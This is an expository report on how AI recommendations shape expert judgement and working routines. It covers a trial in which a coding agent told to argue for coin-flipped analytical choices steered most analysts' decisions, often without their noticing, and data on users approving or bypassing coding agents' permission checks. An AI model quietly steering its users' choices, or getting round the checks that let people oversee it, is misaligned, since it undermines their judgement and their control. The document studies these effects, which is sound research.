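In a separate analysis, the agent's four upstream preferences, which were set by coin flips, were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time the analysts reached the final recommendation, their estimate was usually on one side of the board's threshold, which left the agent little to argue about. Someone who looked only at this last step could therefore miss the agent's earlier influence and conclude that the analysts had kept control of the decision that mattered.

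Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "we could largely predict what an analyst would recommend from the coin flips alone". This is a little too strong, because the 82% comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. It also leaves out the analysts who chose a compromise, a one-year trial of the service, and the published percentages imply that about a quarter of all analysts did so. Four predictors can fit a few dozen recommendations partly by luck, so repeating the experiment might well give a lower figure.

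The trial may understate how far an ordinary agent can shift an estimate, because independent coin flips set the agent's preferences. The agent often pushed the estimate up with one preference and down with the next, so some of its influence cancelled out. This would not happen with an agent whose preferences all favoured the same conclusion. KIberblick reports that when the researchers assigned the agent no side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Real agents therefore have their own preferences, which are the same for most users and could also reduce variety across teams.

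### Whether it matters who chooses

One could argue that the agent did no harm if both options are defensible, since the cooperative gets a competent analysis either way. Without the agent, the analysts might have chosen for largely arbitrary reasons, such as which method they had learned first.

This would be a good answer if the options led to similar conclusions, but here they could lead to opposite ones. The choice between yield per hectare and yield relative to costs also depends on whether the cooperative would rather grow more food or spend less growing it. Its board could have answered that, but an analyst who accepts the agent's preference may never realise that she should ask the board.

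The usual checks don't help much, because a reviewer who looks for mistakes will find correct code and a respectable method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, argues that before signing an analysis, he should be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change its conclusions. This test is more demanding than checking the calculations, and it would have shown the board how much the conclusions depended on the definition of productivity.

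### What the analysts said about authorship

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option, without letting them look back at their conversations with the agent. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

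The analysts also rated whose recommendation it was, and 52% considered it more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own. Average confidence in the recommendation was 71 out of 100 among those who had followed all four of the agent's preferences and 73 among those who had departed from at least one, so confidence did not help identify the analysts who had deferred most.

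The evidence doesn't establish that the analysts were subconsciously manipulated, although the economist Alex Imas described the result as a classic case of this, according to 新智元. The agent made its arguments openly, and the analysts could read them. People who are convinced by a colleague's argument often repeat it without naming the colleague, especially when they are asked why they chose an option rather than who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or went along with the agent without being convinced.

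Either way, a company can't rely on its employees' explanations to find out how much an agent influenced them. The 15% is a poor measure of that influence, given the flip rate of 72 points found using the coin flips. Wright reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that a coin flip had determined the agent's preferences.

### How far to trust the trial

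The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is supposed to stop researchers from choosing their measures after seeing which ones give interesting results, and registering late weakens this protection. This is a minor problem for the main finding, because the agreement rate is a simple count, the chance rate is 50% by design, and no reasonable choice of method would turn 86% into 50%. It is more of a concern for borderline results, such as the 17-point effect on the final recommendation.

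The setting is a bigger limitation, because the cooperative was fictional, the data were synthetic, and there was only one task. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Someone who had worked for a real cooperative for ten years might have known what its board meant by productivity, and would have had a better reason to resist the agent. The researchers also told the agent to advocate one side. Without that instruction, an agent with the same preference might mention it more casually or present both options.

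According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. Inexperience could still have contributed, since almost a third of the analysts had worked in data analysis for two years or less, and a trial of 50 people could have missed a fairly large difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

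### Faster work with fewer serious errors

The 50 analysts who used Claude Code finished in a median of 65 minutes, and three of them (6%) made severe errors in their methods or code. Another 11 analysts worked without AI and took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them (55%) made severe errors.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to use AI. They flipped coins to assign preferences to the agents of people who were already using it, and 新智元 reports that the other 11 chose to work without it. The difference in error rates between the two groups is too large to put down to chance, even with so few people. But analysts who avoid AI may differ in skill, up-to-date knowledge or motivation from those who use it, so we can't tell from the figures how many errors the agent prevented.

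An agent could plausibly have prevented many of the severe errors, since these systems are good at writing correct code. That would not contradict the rest of the trial, because a severe error is a failure to carry out an analysis properly, while the four decisions were choices between proper analyses. The same agent can reduce mistakes and also settle questions that the analyst was supposed to judge for herself.

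However, delegating more to AI does not always improve the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output.

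These participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more. The study also compares heavy users of an agent with light users, while the trial compares users with non-users. Both patterns could hold if an agent helps most people avoid basic coding errors but people who stop checking its work miss the errors it makes.

### Effects that remain when the AI is gone

In the cases so far, a recommendation changed a later decision by changing the options or evidence available. A recommendation can also change a person's own judgement. Researchers test for this by taking the AI away and seeing whether the person returns to their earlier way of deciding.

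In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked volunteers to classify images of tissue samples for a made-up disease. Some volunteers had help from an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of image, and they tended to repeat its mistakes. When they later classified images without help, they kept making the same type of error.

In 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed how such a bias can grow as it passes between people and machines. Participants briefly saw groups of faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. They initially answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this slight tendency and answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then judged each group before seeing the algorithm's answer. Over the course of the experiment, the share of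 their own answers that were "more sad" rose from about 50% to about 56%.

The participants had learned a tendency from the algorithm's earlier answers and applied it to new faces. They judged each face before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they could not have been copying it. Something similar could happen to a recruiter whose system ranks career changers too low. After a few months of using its rankings, she might mark down a career changer who applies by email, outside the system. If engineers then retrain the system on her decisions, it will learn her new tendency.

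Carry-over can also improve later decisions. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants judged the movement of dots on a screen, and working with an accurate algorithm made their own judgements more accurate. A recruiter could likewise learn from a good ranking system that a qualification she used to ignore predicts success. People can also pick up a system's errors this way, so the value of carry-over depends on how good the system is.

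### Borrowed confidence

People can also adopt an AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict others' incomes. Each participant completed 40 tasks alone, then 40 with an AI that stated how confident it was, then another 40 alone. The first 40 measured participants' initial confidence, and the last 40 showed whether any change lasted.

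The AI advised some participants, worked as an equal partner with others, and made the decisions while the rest supervised it. In each group, some participants learned immediately whether each decision was correct, and others did not.

Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer to the AI's level when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. Earlier studies had found the same alignment between people who make decisions together. Li and colleagues discuss imitation, which is often unconscious, as a likely explanation.

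This can affect later decisions even if the person's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose the recruiter's judgements are right 70% of the time and she is about 70% confident in them. She asks a colleague for a second opinion whenever her confidence is below 75%. After she works with a system that usually reports 90% confidence, her own confidence rises to 80%. She is still right only 70% of the time, but she no longer asks her colleague.

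The alignment could equally correct existing overconfidence. If the recruiter had started 90% confident and the system usually reported 70%, moving towards it would have made her confidence more realistic. Whether she ends up better or worse calibrated depends on where she started and on how the system's confidence compares with her own accuracy.

Li and colleagues point out a problem with giving each decision to whoever is more certain, the person or the AI. This works only if a person's confidence helps predict whether she is right. If she has absorbed the AI's confidence, comparing the two will no longer reveal which cases she handles better. The same problem complicates the bank's plan to check whether its loan officers are right when they feel surest, because years of working with the software may already have changed how sure they feel.

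An online experiment with 120 short tasks can't show how long the effect would last in a job. The role of feedback gives some reason to think the effect could be stronger in hiring than in work where people soon learn whether they were right. A recruiter may wait a year to find out how the person she appointed has done, and she will almost never find out how the people she rejected would have done.

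## How AI recommendations change working routines

A recruiter who has learned to judge applicants the way an AI ranking system does keeps that habit when she changes jobs, but the hiring routine stays at the organisation because other people's work depends on it. Once shortlists of ten arrive every month, managers keep ten interview slots free, the personnel department stops budgeting for the time it took to read 200 applications, and someone adds a box for the AI score to the approval form. The recruiter's successor has to fill in that box even if he thinks the scores are worthless.

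### From a trial to an assumption

An AI recommendation can become part of a working routine in four steps. People try it on a few cases, check it against their own judgement, give it a fixed place in the order of work, and eventually plan other work assuming it will be available. Organisations don't always take these steps in order, and adoption can stall or end at any of them.

*Transition to Human-AI Work* (Ruissalo, 2024) follows the adoption of AI at a large Finnish accounting firm through 66 interviews in 2020 and 2021. The firm's accountants had entered most invoice postings by hand, choosing an account and a VAT value for each purchase. The firm built an AI system to predict both. Only a couple of accountants had taken part in the pilot by early 2020. That autumn the system was handling invoices for about 100 client companies, and by spring 2021 it was in full use.

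The firm's design made it easy to reduce automation. When the system's confidence in a prediction fell below a threshold, it listed the invoice for an accountant to correct or confirm. Accountants could also switch the system off for one client, or for one of that client's suppliers. If the system repeatedly posted one supplier's invoices wrongly, they could therefore return to handling those invoices manually without ending the whole project.

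Returning to the old routine becomes harder once other work depends on the AI's recommendations. A recruiter who dislikes the ranking system after a month's trial can go back to reading the applications. But if the company fills fifty posts a year and has cut the reading time from its budget, it has to find 500 hours a year to read 10,000 applications at three minutes each. It would also have to change the form, the interview calendar and managers' expectation that they will be told a candidate's score.

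### Four workplaces before generative AI

The most detailed evidence comes from researchers who spent long periods in workplaces. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is about radiologists, and *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg and colleagues, 2022) is about police intelligence officers. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) covers a sales organisation, and *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) covers the developers of a hiring system. The AI systems in all four studies predated today's chatbots and agents. They made predictions or marked images, and users could not discuss the output with them.

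| Study | Setting and method | What changed | Who gained influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebovitz and colleagues | Three departments of a US hospital; over 500 hours of observation from 2019 | All departments opened the AI's results, but only one regularly used them | Nobody clearly; radiologists kept control of diagnoses |
| Waardenburg and colleagues | Dutch police; 31 months of ethnography | Intelligence officers began translating crime predictions for managers | The intelligence officers |
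| Pachidi and colleagues | A sales organisation; field study | Model predictions replaced personal knowledge of customers as the basis for sales | The model's supporters |
| Van den Broek and colleagues | Developers of a hiring system at a large international organisation; two years of ethnography | A system meant to do without hiring experts came to include their knowledge | Developers and the experts they consulted |

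### Radiologists who opened the results and ignored them

The radiologists all followed regulatory guidelines by forming their own judgement before clicking to see the AI's result. All three AI tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their output. In every department, the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, but it regularly influenced the final diagnosis only in the department that looked for lung cancer.

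The lung radiologists investigated disagreements with the AI by zooming in on the spot it had marked, scrolling through the surrounding tissue, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. In one case the AI marked three spots that a radiologist had passed over, and after examining them he accepted two and rejected one. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation practices". The radiologists could check what they needed to know, whether a spot looked like a nodule, even though they could not find out why the tool had marked it.

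The breast radiologists also had detailed images, but each read scans for more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The AI had marked a lot of harmless tissue over the years, and the radiologists had come to think its marks were not worth a second look. They only glanced at most of the marks.

In the third department, radiologists estimated the age of children's bones by comparing one X-ray of the hand with a textbook of standard images at one-year intervals. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which the radiologists could not confirm. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, so they rarely changed their minds. The software had already entered its estimate in the report before they opened the case, which shows that a form can include by default a recommendation that the person filling it in does not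 trust.

The breast and bone-age radiologists ignored most of the AI results, so their routine changed little beyond one small added step. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that using AI without examining its claims is essentially automation, but that applies to someone who accepts every result, which these radiologists did not do. We don't know whether ignoring the results harmed patients, because the hospital lacked full information about their later health.

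AI recommendations can become a firmly established part of a working routine. One lung radiologist could still make a diagnosis alone, but she no longer felt finished without the AI's results. When a technical fault kept them from loading, she messaged and then phoned the technician, and started on another case while she waited. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report.

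These tools are now old, and Knowable Magazine (2026) describes AI that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. Breast radiologists would have more reason to examine an AI's marks if those marks were usually right. But accuracy alone may not change the routine. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, says radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol propose that AI and radiologists do separate tasks rather than work on the same one.

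### Reworked predictions and pretended compliance

Managers may receive an AI's output from someone who has already changed it. The Dutch police had an algorithm that predicted crime, and intelligence officers had the job of translating its predictions for police managers. According to Waardenburg and colleagues, the officers began as messengers who passed the predictions on, then became interpreters who added explanations. Eventually they became curators, selecting what managers would see and substituting their own judgement for the algorithm's.

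The officers could do this because neither they nor the managers could see how the algorithm reached its predictions. A manager who can't examine a prediction has to rely on whoever explains it. She may believe she is following the algorithm when she is following an officer's opinion of it. If the police then measure how well "the algorithm" works, their results will reflect both the algorithm's predictions and the officers' opinions of them.

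The officers may well have improved the advice by changing it, since they knew things about policing that were not in the data, but their influence was hard to see. Similarly, an assistant in a company might remove three names from the AI's shortlist and add two of his own before the recruiter opens it, without telling her. The recruiter could not then correct his mistakes or learn from his better choices.

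Employees who dislike a system can also pretend to use it. In the sales organisation, they appeared to comply with the new technology while trying to avoid real change. Pachidi and colleagues found that this "symbolic conformity" unintentionally led to the technology's full implementation. The conformity made symbolic advocacy of the technology possible, which encouraged more pretence.

In hiring, for example, a recruiter might choose candidates in her own way but tick a box saying that she used the AI ranking. Her managers would see from the records that she used the ranking for every hire, and because the hires were good, they would credit the system. Its supporters could then cite these figures to argue for cutting her reading time. She could hardly object that the ranking is useless without admitting that she never used it.

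Pachidi and colleagues describe the result as a change in the organisation's "regime of knowing", which covers what is worth knowing, how people should find it out and who has the authority to decide. Sales staff had relied on personal contact and strong relationships with customers. The organisation moved to predictions from large datasets, although the staff had set out to prevent this. Staff who pretend to comply can protect the old routine for a while, but they also produce records that make the new one look successful.

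People can rework a system before it makes its first recommendation. Van den Broek and colleagues observed developers who wanted to build a hiring system without experts' input and let the algorithm find patterns in the data. As the developers and hiring experts worked with the technology, both groups began to reflect on how experts judged candidates. The developers went back and forth between excluding that expertise and including it, and eventually combined it with the algorithm's results. The score a recruiter sees from such a system therefore partly reflects other people's views of what makes a good candidate.

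### Drafting with generative AI

Employees can bring generative AI into their routines without a project team by trying it on their own tasks. Klenk (2026), in *Enacting Large Language Models at Work*, observed seven employees in areas such as sales, marketing and engineering at a small German electronics manufacturer between June and August 2025. Most used the AI in what Klenk calls a "sandwich", in which a person framed the task, the AI wrote a draft, and the person checked and refined it.

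Employees began by trial and error and gradually settled on prompts they could reuse. The AI's share of the work still varied, because employees took a task back, sometimes partway through, when the AI invented facts or got the formatting wrong. A step can thus have a stable place in a routine even if it keeps shifting between the person and the AI.

The AI also changed who talked to whom, because employees used it for some tasks that might otherwise have involved a colleague. Generative AI could therefore remove a person from the process, whereas the police algorithm had added one between the prediction and the decision. If a sales employee no longer asks an engineer to check a product description, the engineer loses influence over it without anyone deciding that he should.

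This master's thesis is based on fourteen hours of observation and about four hours of interviews at a company that had only recently begun to use the technology. It gives a believable picture of how habits form in the first few months, but we can't learn from it how common those habits are or whether careful checking lasts.

### Who decides in agentic coding

Coding agents provide far more data because the software records each session. In Claude Code, a turn starts when the user writes an instruction. The agent then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

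Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. They made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

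The agent took more actions per instruction when it made more of the decisions. Each instruction led to about 8 actions when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The 70% may overstate how much control people have over planning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks one makes a planning decision, but from options the agent wrote. The analysts in the farming-cooperative trial also nominally made their own choices, but they mostly followed the agent's preferences. Readers can tell from a transcript who settled a question, but not what the person would have chosen with a different agent.

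### Approving less and interrupting more

For most of this period, Claude Code asked users to approve its actions by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. The rise in automatic approval may therefore not mean that users became complacent.

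Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, they have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. They approve fewer actions but may be just as attentive.

Good evidence suggests that users were already paying little attention when they gave these approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show inattention. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%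 when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

These testers were not working on their own code, and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was replacing the prompts. Still, a refusal rate of 5% is so low that a developer who turns the prompts off after an hour may lose little protection. If she spends the saved time reading the plan and testing the result, her supervision could improve.

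Many users had already found ways to avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. As in the sales organisation, people formally followed a procedure while avoiding the effort it was meant to require.

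Pretended compliance helped to establish the new system in the sales case and to remove the old check in coding. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans used "auto mode" by default, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Automatic approval has since become a poorer measure of trust, because a user may have just kept the default.

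An independent dataset also suggests that people keep judging the agent's work after they stop directing each step. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote it themselves.

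However, people can object only to problems they notice. Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent may not have caused the gap. But a program can do what its user asked and still have a security flaw, and users who often complain about visible faults may not be checking for flaws like these.

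### The limits of counting interruptions

More interruptions do not necessarily mean that experienced users step in more often overall, because they also lose the chance to reject requests. Suppose a turn involves four requests for permission, and a user rejects each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others. She will reject at least one in

$$1 - 0.97^4 \approx 11\%$$

of turns. If she also interrupts in another 5%, she steps in during about 16% of turns. After she turns the prompts off and interrupts in 9% of turns, she steps in less often than before. Anthropic does not report rejections and interruptions together by experience, so we can't tell which way the total moved. The Decoder (2026) was more cautious in its account of the same data, noting that experienced users granted more freedom but did not intervene much more often.

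Users interrupt agents for various reasons, not only to correct them. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's records don't measure users' attention, so when nobody interrupts, the user may be watching closely or doing something else.

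The users who reached 750 sessions were also unusually active. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. The beginners include many people who would soon give up or use the agent only occasionally. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from who uses the agent heavily rather than from what users learn. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

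The data on expertise give the monitoring explanation some further support. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from users whom the AI classifier rated as experts, compared with five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. The classifier based its ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so the ratings are a doubtful measure of knowledge. But they suggest that people who check the agent's work also give it more to do.

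Some organisations are moving from monitoring AI agents as they work to reviewing what they finish. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents run research overnight and return finished code changes for engineers to review in the morning, by which time an agent may have taken hundreds of steps. Reviewing work at the end is reasonable if tests or a careful reading will reveal most mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check, and that the shift may be slower or take another form where checking an answer requires as much expertise as producing it. A recruiter, for example, can't run a test on a shortlist, so watching for signs of trouble would be a poor substitute for reading applications.

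### How the theory compares with the field

Murray and colleagues' table in *Humans and Technology* implies that with augmenting technology, a routine can change through the model or through the person who uses it. In Lebovitz and colleagues' radiology study, any change had to come from the radiologists, because US rules did not let a clinical AI system keep learning after approval and so the tools stayed the same during the study.

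All three departments belonged in the same cell of the table, but one regularly used the AI's results and two did not. The table shows where a change can come from, but not whether it will happen. To predict that, we would also need to know how much time people have, whether they have other evidence to examine, and whether the AI helps with something they are unsure about.

The police study shows a different gap in the table, which includes only two parties. Formally, technology found the patterns and police managers chose what to do, which is an augmenting arrangement. Once the intelligence officers replaced predictions with their own judgement, people were both finding the patterns and choosing what to do. The managers' formal authority and the software had not changed, so an observer would have noticed the shift only by following the prediction from desk to desk.

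In the sales organisation, the technology changed the routine even though staff were trying not to use it. Much of the change came from what people claimed about the technology. The table leaves out these claims, as well as the managers' threats that Fisher and Fleming observed on the railways.

Coding agents fit the table better, but their category depends on whether we look at a whole session or a single command. Over a whole session, people mostly decide what to do and the agent decides how, so the agent is an augmenting technology. For single commands in a session with automatic approval, the agent both works out the approach and selects the action, so it is an automating technology. A user's rule that certain commands may always run is an arresting technology, because a person wrote it and the software applies it without asking again.

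The table also implies that automating technology allows the changes that are hardest to notice, but the support for this is only anecdotal. In a conversation that the software developer Simon Willison published on his blog in July 2026, a member of the Claude Code team said of approving commands, which had been part of his daily work about a year earlier, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." But most people forget old software quickly, and someone who builds the product is not a typical user.

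These studies hardly test the other half of the theory, which concerns how well routines respond to feedback. To test it, researchers would need to know how decisions turned out and whether people changed the routine as a result. The radiologists seldom learned what happened to their patients in the long run, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone used the code after a session ended.

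## What organisations learn and forget when they follow AI

A bank can improve its lending only if it learns how its decisions turned out. When loan officers follow the software's recommendations, the software also affects what the bank learns. A recommendation to refuse usually leads to a refusal, and the bank then can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid. Its records therefore contain outcomes only for the loans it made. Engineers train the next version of the software on those records, and managers use them to judge whether the current version works.

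### Outcomes nobody records

Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits two 2017 papers, one led by Kleinberg and one by Lakkaraju, with formalising the problem. The bank wants to know whether an applicant would repay, but a model trained on its past loans only predicts repayment among applicants its officers would have approved.

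Suppose the software marks 300 applicants for refusal in a year, and officers override it for 15 of them. Only those 15 outcomes can test whether the refusals were right. If three of the 15 default, the default rate is 20%. Even if the officers had picked the 15 at random, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{15}} \approx 0.20,$$

or 20 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to 40%. (This formula is rough for so few cases, and an exact calculation gives 4% to 48%.) With 60 overrides and the same default rate, the margin would still be about 10 points.

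That range is too wide to be useful. The bank in the earlier example earned 20 from a good loan and lost 80 on a default, so it broke even at a default rate of 20%. At 10% it would gain 10 per loan on average, and at 30% it would lose 10, so after 60 overrides the bank still can't tell whether the software's refusals save or cost it money.

The sample of overrides is also skewed, because an officer overrides the software for applicants she expects to repay, perhaps having met them and learned something that isn't in the file. Suppose 30% of the 300 applicants would default, but only 10% of the 15 she chose do. The bank sees one or two defaults, decides that the software is too strict, and loses money when it relaxes the rule. The error could also go the other way, if officers mostly make exceptions for customers who complain loudly. Fear of blame makes the sample even less typical, because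 a worried officer overrides the software only for the applicants she is surest about.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see information that the algorithm lacks. The data may then narrow the answer only to a range. In our example, the default rate among the 300 could be anywhere from 1% (3/300), if the 285 refused applicants would all have repaid, to 96% (288/300), if they would all have defaulted.

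Statisticians can get a single figure by assuming that officers' choices depended only on recorded information and chance, and that every kind of applicant had some probability of getting a loan. *Learning under selective labels* disputes the second assumption. Experienced officers may agree so consistently about some kinds of applicant that nobody ever lends to them, and no statistical correction can recover the missing outcomes.

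### Mistakes that last

The bank learns much more about loans it should have refused than about loans it should have made. Suppose self-employed applicants default 15% of the time, so lending to them is worthwhile. The bank lends to ten of them and three default. Three or more defaults in ten would happen by chance about 18% of the time. If the software now estimates their risk at 30%, it will recommend refusing them. Officers follow the recommendation, so the bank makes no new loans to self-employed applicants that could correct the estimate.

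Suppose instead that the software underestimates another group's risk. The bank keeps lending to that group, defaults accumulate, and the next version of the software estimates the risk better. Underestimates therefore tend to be corrected, but overestimates can last for years. Managers may not suspect a problem, because the default rate falls as the software becomes stricter and they see no record of the profit they missed. Officers' overrides are the main way to correct an overestimate, so it will last longer where officers are more deferential.

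The same problem arises wherever a decision screens people in or out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they decided to investigate.

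*Ground(less) Truth* also stresses that decisions can change outcomes as well as determine which ones people record. If the software rates a borrower as risky, the officer may charge him more interest, and the higher payments may make him default. The bank will then record a correct prediction, although the borrower might have repaid a cheaper loan.

### Fewer ways of doing the job

The bank would have some protection against these mistakes if its branches made different lending decisions. If one branch lends to the self-employed and another does not, head office can compare their results. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that machine learning can reduce this variety. Their theory is about systems that replace human decisions, so it applies to the bank to the extent that its officers defer to the AI.

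The argument has three steps. First, people develop different ways of doing a task because they face different situations and think about which considerations matter, whereas a machine-learning system relies on formal statistical analysis. Second, when such a system replaces many people's judgement, the organisation's routines become more alike, and its staff know less about why a routine works and where it applies. Third, having fewer alternatives and less understanding makes the organisation more prone to "myopia of learning", which Balasubramanian's 2024 summary, *In the News and Trending*, describes as focusing too much on the here and now.

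In a simplified example, adopting an AI model raises a bank's earnings now but could make it miss a larger gain later. Ten branches each have their own lending rule, and the rules earn 100 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The model would earn 110 in every branch, so adopting it raises the bank's total from 1,000 to 1,100. But the best of the ten rules would earn about 115, since the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If head office had found that rule and copied it to every branch, the bank would have earned about 1,150.

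Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances can weaken or strengthen the effect. In the example, the bank would lose nothing if the branches were already following the same handbook, or if head office would never have compared their results. It would lose little if the branches' results differed mostly through luck, because the apparent winner's rule would then be no better than the others. A model that earned 120 would beat even the best branch. The bank could also install the model in five branches and let the other five keep their own rules.

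That last possibility matters most when conditions change, because last year's best rule may no longer be the best. A bank with stable customers and years of data on all of them needs less variety.

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, by Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, reports computer simulations in which machine learning could reduce an organisation's need for people to explore new ideas, so losing some human variety need not be harmful. In the simulations, people's adjustments to the systems mostly helped, but they did harm under some conditions.

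*Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) is more concerned about forgetting. A model trained on old data becomes less accurate as the world changes, so people have to repair it from time to time. The paper proposes that repeated cycles of use and repair can speed up the loss of an organisation's knowledge. At the bank, for example, officers who have not assessed a self-employed applicant by hand for five years may struggle to explain what is wrong with the model.

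Less evidence comes from real organisations. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites Sundaresan and Guler, who found that organisations adopting clinical recommendation systems improved less with experience. This is an association, so adopters may have differed from other organisations in other ways. Balasubramanian notes that his theory did not consider generative AI.

### Whether AI agents vary less than human teams

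Researchers can test variety directly in data analysis by giving many teams the same data and question. In an earlier study, 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same task to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did the task 20 times, without human help or memory of earlier runs. They compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

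| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of statistical models per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Median similarity between two models (1 = identical choices) | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Used the original study's 13 countries | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Largest group of identical models | 3 | 18 | 17 |

The similarity score for two models is the share of their combined analytical choices that appear in both. By this measure, Codex varied less than the human teams and Claude Code varied about as much. Both agents varied less in their choice of countries, which had been an important source of disagreement among the human teams. But they planned some checks that no human team had planned, such as comparing different sources of immigration data.

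Alizadeh and colleagues correctly conclude that the agents did not converge on one standard method, but the similarity score measures variety among statistical models rather than among teams. Claude Code produced many models in each run, and the score compares all of them, both within and across runs. Ten departments that used Claude Code might therefore receive ten long reports that cover much the same range of analyses.

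The agents also worked alone, so the study can't show whether people who use the same agent become more alike. The farming-cooperative trial gives some reason to expect that they do, since analysts there usually followed an agent that nearly always made the same choices when it worked alone. That task depended on a few decisions, while the immigration study left hundreds of details open. An agent could easily vary the details and still make the same main choices every time.

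In the largest experiment of this kind, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three datasets. Even among the 3,303 analyses that passed an AI auditor's check, the analysts often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the spread in results as comparable to that in studies of human analysts.

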